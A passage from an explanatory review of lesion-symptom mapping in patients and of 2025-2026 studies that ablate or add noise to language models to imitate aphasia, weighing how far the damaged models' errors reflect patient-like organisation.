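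These results support the critics' claim that the older procedure could produce impressive maps from nothing, but not their claim that the method cannot be repaired. They do not show that a network explains the symptoms better than lesion location does. Lesions that cause visual deficits often lie in the visual system itself, so moving them elsewhere would weaken the map even if no distant region were involved. To separate the two explanations, researchers could test whether the network predicts deficits in new patients better than lesion location alone does. Askham mentions a 2020 study in which lesion network mapping failed to predict deficits after stroke, though Boes says his laboratory often finds that it improves predictions.

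Later studies have adopted stricter comparisons. A July 2026 study, *A lesion-derived brain network of somatic symptoms for transdiagnostic individual application*, compared 21 lesions that caused bodily symptoms with 97 that did not, and with randomly placed points. In November, *Heterogeneous Negative Gray Matter Volume Deviations Converge on a Shared Depression Circuit* cited the dispute and did not treat similarity between whole maps as evidence of a depression circuit. For comparison, the study randomly moved each patient's areas of shrunken tissue and kept the healthy connections the same.

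*Critical-Network Lesion-Symptom Mapping* (2026) instead searches for a set of regions whose combined damage best predicts test scores. The method assumes that performance falls in proportion to that damage, which fits regions that contribute independently better than regions that can compensate for each other.

### Chosen lesions, exact repetition and an undamaged copy

An experimenter working on an artificial network can choose every lesion. In the example of A and B, neurologists would have to wait for patients with damage to B alone, while the experimenter could ablate B. The experimenter can also remove units that no natural process would damage together. Neurologists can silence parts of a healthy brain with magnetic stimulation, but only briefly and only in accessible parts of the cortex.

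The experimenter can also repeat a test exactly on a network, because a network with frozen weights gives the same output for the same input if its program makes no random choices. A patient tires, improves with practice and may recover between tests, so a change in the score may not be due to the lesion.

Finally, an experimenter who ablates a network keeps an undamaged copy and can compare it with the ablated one to see how the ablation changed every later unit. Voxel-based mapping compares different people, who also differ in age, education and health, and few patients took the relevant test before their stroke. Lesion network mapping has to rely on connections measured in other, healthy people. With a network, the experimenter can also measure all four scores needed to calculate the interaction between any two units, whereas a stroke patient usually provides only one.

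## Language models damaged to produce aphasia

Since 2025, several research groups have damaged language models and given them tests designed for people with brain damage. They hope to use the damaged models in place of patients in experiments, or to learn from the errors how the models organise language. Both uses depend on whether models that make the same errors as patients do so for the same reasons.

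Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain damage, most often a stroke. In Broca's aphasia, people speak in short, effortful phrases and often drop small words and word endings, but they understand others relatively well. In Wernicke's aphasia, speech is fluent but carries little meaning, and comprehension is poor. People with conduction aphasia mainly have trouble repeating what they hear, and people with anomic aphasia have trouble finding words.

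### Removing experts and neurons

One of the first of these studies, *Emergent modularity in large language models* (2025), found that the problems with meaning in Wernicke's aphasia were fairly easy to imitate and the problems with grammar in Broca's were harder. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) then compared two kinds of model in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 64 experts in each of its 16 layers, and it uses eight experts per layer for each token. OLMo is a dense model, which uses all its neurons for every token.

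To choose what to remove, they trained copies of both models on transcripts of aphasic speech, 313 from people with Broca's aphasia and 63 from people with Wernicke's. They ranked the units, which were experts in OLMoE and small groups of neurons in OLMo, by how much each contributed to this training. They then disabled the highest-ranked units in the original models, up to 2% of the total, or about 20 experts in OLMoE. They either set a unit's output to zero or replaced its weights with random numbers.

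Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested both models on the Western Aphasia Battery, using only the questions that work as text. The battery combines speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into a score from 0 to 100, and a person who scores below 93.8 has aphasia. In both models, removing the chosen units produced more systematic, aphasia-like declines than removing the same number of random units. The effects were more localised in OLMoE.

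Some of that localisation may come from the model's design, as Wang, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. An expert processes only the tokens the model sends it, so removing it doesn't change how that layer processes other tokens. Their ranking also identifies units that matter when a model learns to imitate aphasic speech, which need not be the units whose loss would cause such speech.

### Matching the naming errors of 278 patients

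In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the errors of individual patients. They had results from 278 people with aphasia who took the 175-picture Philadelphia Naming Test. Their model was LLaVA 1.6, which combines an image reader with a 40-layer language model.

They added noise to the weights of one layer at a time, often changing a weight by about its own magnitude. They tested 4,000 combinations of layer, share of units affected and noise strength, each with 50 random draws. A trained classifier sorted the answers into seven categories: correct, no response and the five kinds of error below.

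| Error | Relation to the right word | Example from a damaged model |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Similar meaning | "corn" for peas |
| Formal | A real word with a similar sound | "pair" for pear |
| Mixed | Similar meaning and sound | "pencil" for pen |
| Unrelated | A real word with neither | "ideas" for tractor |
| Neologism | Not a word | "sassd" for tractor |

Yang and colleagues counted a category as matched if the model's score differed from the patient's by no more than a person's score typically changes when they retake the test. At least one of the 200,000 damaged models matched six or more of the seven categories for 97.8% of patients, and all seven for 79.5%.

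These percentages depend heavily on the number of damaged models available for each patient.

| Candidates for each patient | Patients matched in at least six categories |
|---|---|
| 5 artificial profiles | 25.8% |
| 5 damaged models | 34.9% |
| 4,000 damaged models (one draw per setting) | 90.9% |
| 200,000 damaged models | 97.8% |

Yang and colleagues made the artificial profiles by drawing the count in each category independently from the models' results, which removes any relation between the categories. The real models did 1.35 times as well, so their combinations of errors resemble those of patients somewhat more than chance combinations do. But with a threshold of five categories, the artificial profiles did just as well. The comparison also used only five candidates on each side. Without a search through 200,000 artificial profiles, we cannot tell how much of the 97.8% is due to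 the size of the search.

The models made too few formal errors. These made up at most 3.5% of answers when averaged over all layers, and 8.4% in the most susceptible layer, compared with an average of 38% in patients who made mainly formal errors. Even the example in the table is doubtful, because a patient who said "pair" aloud would have named the pear correctly. Because the threshold is six categories, a model can fail on formal errors and still count as a match. Of the six patients whom no model matched, four made mainly formal errors.

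Yang and colleagues explain that the model does not look up words by sound. Damage can make it produce a non-word that resembles the right word, but rarely a real word that does. This mismatch is better evidence about how the model is organised than the matches are, because it persisted through a very large search.

### Predicting a brain lesion from a model's errors

Earlier in 2026, many of the same researchers had tried to connect a model's errors to places in the brain. Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, reversed the usual direction of lesion-deficit mapping and predicted lesions from errors. They proceeded as follows:

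1. Using 214 patients, they fitted a formula for each of 24 brain regions that predicts the amount of damage there from the patient's naming errors. The best formula explained 26% of the variation between patients.
2. They added noise to single layers of LLaVA 1.6, recorded its errors and put them into the formulas. This gave a predicted lesion for each damaged model.
3. They found the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's and averaged their lesions.
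4. They tested whether the predicted lesion resembled this average more than it resembled the average lesion of five random patients.

Choosing patients with similar errors improved the match between predicted and real lesions for 67.1% of 1,987 damaged models on a naming test, where chance would give about half. On a second test, which included completing sentences, it did so for 68.3% of 2,228 models. The gains were small. The median correlation between predicted and real lesions rose by 0.07 on the naming test and 0.08 on the second test.

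This procedure cannot show that the model is organised like a brain, because its formulas use only the model's error rates and no information about its internal structure. If the formulas work for patients, they will predict a lesion for any realistic set of error rates that resembles the lesions of patients with similar errors, even if the rates were randomly generated. The formulas also came from the same patients whose lesions were used to check them.

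The second main result has the same problem. The formulas predicted lesions in a lower pathway through the temporal lobe for models with many semantic errors, and in an upper pathway for models with many sound errors. Human patients show this pattern too, but the formulas were fitted to patient data that already contained it.

Fridriksson and colleagues do not claim that the mechanisms are the same in patients and models. They point out that patients often fail to respond because they cannot retrieve a word, whereas a heavily damaged model may fail because its text generation has broken down altogether. Studies also disagree about which layers are most vulnerable to damage. Fridriksson and colleagues found the earliest layers relatively robust, but in Yang and colleagues' study of the same model, damage to the first layer reduced accuracy to 20.2% on average, compared with 71.9% for the last.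 Until researchers explain this difference, pairing particular layers with particular brain regions would be premature.

### Symptoms in damaged models and in patients

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, concluded that damaged models mostly do not resemble people with aphasia. They damaged five models, each with about a billion parameters, by setting between 25% and 100% of the weights in one weight matrix of one layer to zero. They tested the models with a shortened version of *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (2025), which adapts a clinical test for models that only read and write text. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked which symptoms appeared in each of 112,426 responses and in each of 6,000 samples of human speech, 5,000 from people with aphasia and 1,000 from people without it.

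The table shows how often the symptoms in each category appeared on average.

| Category | People | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 17.6% | 4.4% |
| Grammar | 18.5% | 1.1% |
| Fluency | 13.9% | 1.4% |
| Sound | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Other, such as repetition and straying off topic | 15.1% | 32.3% |

Difficulty finding words appeared in 22.2% of the human samples and 0.3% of the models' responses. The symptoms also combined differently. In a smaller set of texts that speech therapists had marked, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, but only 3 did in models. Of 306 human texts, 50 fitted a classical type of aphasia, but none of the 255 model texts did.

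The average rates are not quite a fair comparison. Most of the people were in the sample because they had aphasia, but Roll and colleagues included every ablation, even mild ones and those in late layers that had almost no effect. Part of the models' repetition also comes from always choosing the most likely next token. Neither problem easily explains why the symptoms combined so differently.

Roll and colleagues described what damage usually does, while Yang and colleagues searched for the best match to each patient. Their results are compatible because some damage can imitate a patient's naming errors even if most damage produces something else.

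Roll and colleagues also found that ablation within a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model produced no detectable symptoms, but ablating several layers together did. Other layers may compensate for damage to one, or a larger model may need more damage before symptoms appear.

### Searching for heads that produce aphasic speech

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of attention heads whose removal makes a model speak like a person with aphasia. The researchers asked models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, two tasks for which they had transcripts from people with and without aphasia.

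The researchers first trained a classifier to recognise healthy speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, and conduction or anomic aphasia. A fifth class contained 259 garbled outputs from damaged models, such as endless loops and stray brackets. They added it because earlier methods, such as removing a few critical neurons, often produce noise that a classifier without this class might mistake for aphasia. The classifier labelled 83.3% of new texts correctly, but it recognised only 38% of those from people with Wernicke's aphasia.

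The search has three steps:

1. **Rank.** Ablate each head alone, and rank the heads by the probability that the classifier then gives to the target, such as Broca's aphasia.
2. **Add.** Ablate the top head, then the top two, and so on, until the probability exceeds 0.5.
3. **Prune.** Restore heads as long as the probability stays above 0.5.

The researchers tried this on seven models with both tasks and three targets: any aphasia, Broca's and Wernicke's. It succeeded in 38 of the 42 settings, and the models produced garbled text in the other four. Experts agreed with the classifier's label for 90% of the damaged models' answers. With 101 heads ablated, Llama-2-13B-chat began its story "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me", although it still answered that it knew the story. Some successes are less convincing. For example, the classifier assigned Broca's aphasia to "You have to ask for it!",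 which is a complete sentence.

The researchers also repeated the method from *Emergent modularity in large language models*, which measures how similar a damaged model's text is to patients' transcripts. In their version, the method succeeded in only two of 36 settings, and the classifier labelled most of the outputs as garbled.

With four newer models added, 54 of 66 settings had successful sets, which ranged from 1 to 578 heads. The table gives example sets for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia and the number of heads they share. The last column gives the overlap expected between two random sets of the same sizes, which is the product of the sizes divided by the number of heads in the model.

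| Model and task | Heads in the model | Broca set | Wernicke set | Shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, sandwich | 1,200 | 146 | 188 | 70 | 22.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, story | 1,024 | 42 | 276 | 36 | 11.3 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat, story | 1,600 | 101 | 109 | 37 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-1B, story | 128 | 27 | 13 | 7 | 2.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B, story | 1,024 | 578 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, sandwich | 896 | 372 | 228 | 220 | 94.7 |

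Across all 13 such pairs, the sets shared 517 heads, compared with 165 expected by chance. The median overlap was 54% of the smaller set. The researchers conclude that the circuits for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia are entangled. But when ablating a single head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too, so many of the shared heads may be ones whose loss disturbs speech in general.

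The effects on other tests support that interpretation. The sets for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia produced the intended type in only one of 184 answers to other prompts, whereas a patient with Broca's aphasia does not become fluent when the subject changes. These sets still damaged the models broadly. Across all 54 sets, including those for any type of aphasia, the median score on 15 short questions about comprehension and repetition fell from 8.5 to 4. Six of the 15 Broca sets left the model with no correct answers, although people with Broca's aphasia understand language relatively well.

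### What ranking by single removals may have missed

The search ablates heads together, but it ranks them by the effect of ablating each one alone. For 1,305 of the 1,600 heads in Llama-2-13B-chat, ablating the head alone did not change a word of the story. These heads all tie in the ranking, so the search takes them in layer order. The ranking therefore cannot identify two heads among them that back each other up.

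The search can still include such a pair if it continues long enough. For the Wernicke set in Llama-2-7B-chat, it added 740 heads, more than 560 of them tied, before the probability passed 0.5, and pruning then reduced the set to 276. A search that succeeds sooner may never test the pair. The position of the heads in a large set therefore depends partly on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule.

Pruning does not solve this problem. After pruning, restoring any single head normally lowers the target probability to 0.5 or below, but a smaller set with quite different heads might also work. To look for one, the researchers could break ties at random and compare the resulting sets. They could also rank the remaining heads again after each addition, much as Gong and colleagues did to find backups in GPT-2 small.

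The researchers tried one method that tests whole sets from the start. It samples 64 sets of heads at a time and gradually favours the heads that appear in the best ones, so it can find heads that matter only together. It succeeded in 23 of the 42 settings, 22 of them in the small Pythia models. It tested at most 1,280 sets per setting, so its failures do not rule out other sets.

Producing the target type of aphasia required damaging nearly every head in a set, but this doesn't show that the heads form a circuit for fluent speech. When the researchers restored one head's normal output while the model read the prompt, the target type usually disappeared, but 80% of the resulting answers were garbled and only 13% resembled healthy speech. If the heads had been backups for fluent speech, restoring one should have brought fluent speech back. Removing a random direction from the damaged models'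 activity also eliminated the target type in at least 50 of the 54 cases. The aphasia-like answers seem to depend on a precise balance of damage that almost any further change disrupts.

### The same errors from different damage

A matching error profile is weak evidence of matching organisation, because different kinds of damage can produce the same errors. Suppose a system names a picture of a cat by giving each word a score, adding random noise and choosing the word with the highest total. The scores are 10 for "cat", 8 for "dog" and 1 for "table". One kind of damage halves the scores, and another doubles the noise. For the same random noise, the second kind gives totals twice as large as the first, so the same word has the highest total and both systems say "dog" equally often. Their error rates match in this way on every picture, so testing more pictures would not distinguish the two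 kinds of damage.

A second intervention, such as a hint that adds 2 to the score of "cat" after the damage, can distinguish the two damaged systems. In the system with halved scores, "cat" would then lead "dog" by 7 to 4. In the system with doubled noise, it would lead by 12 to 8, which is equivalent to 6 to 4 with normal noise, so the hint helps the first system more.

Language models can produce aphasic speech without having any part removed. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* also calculated the difference between a model's average activity when it read patients' transcripts and when it read healthy ones, then added this difference to the activity of an intact model. Adding the difference for Broca's aphasia led the classifier to label the output as Broca's aphasia for all 11 models on both tasks, while the difference for Wernicke's aphasia produced the matching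 label in 12 of 22 cases.

Unlike the ablations, this often worked on new prompts. At least one of two experts recognised the intended type in 44 of 76 answers for Broca's aphasia and 44 of 77 for Wernicke's. The models may have been imitating a style of speech they could already represent, whereas a patient with the same symptoms has lost an ability. Similar speech alone therefore cannot show what has gone wrong.

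A stronger test would use one set of results to choose the damaged model and another to check it:

1. Choose a damaged model for each patient using only the patient's naming errors.
2. Without changing the damage, use the model to predict how the patient will do on comprehension, repetition and naming with hints.
3. Make the same predictions from the scores of other patients with similar naming errors, without using a model.

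If the damaged model predicts better, its internal organisation has supplied information that the naming errors did not contain. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether their matches extend to other tasks, or whether the damaged models would respond to treatment as patients do. Treatment could be studied, because *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) showed that retraining a damaged model's surviving experts partly restored its language. Researchers could test whether the exercises that help a damaged model most also help the patient it matches.

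Researchers could test location in a similar way. For each patient, they would find the layer where damage best reproduces the patient's errors, then check whether knowing that layer predicts the lesion's location better than the errors alone do. They would need to check this in patients whose lesions they had not used to relate layers to brain regions.
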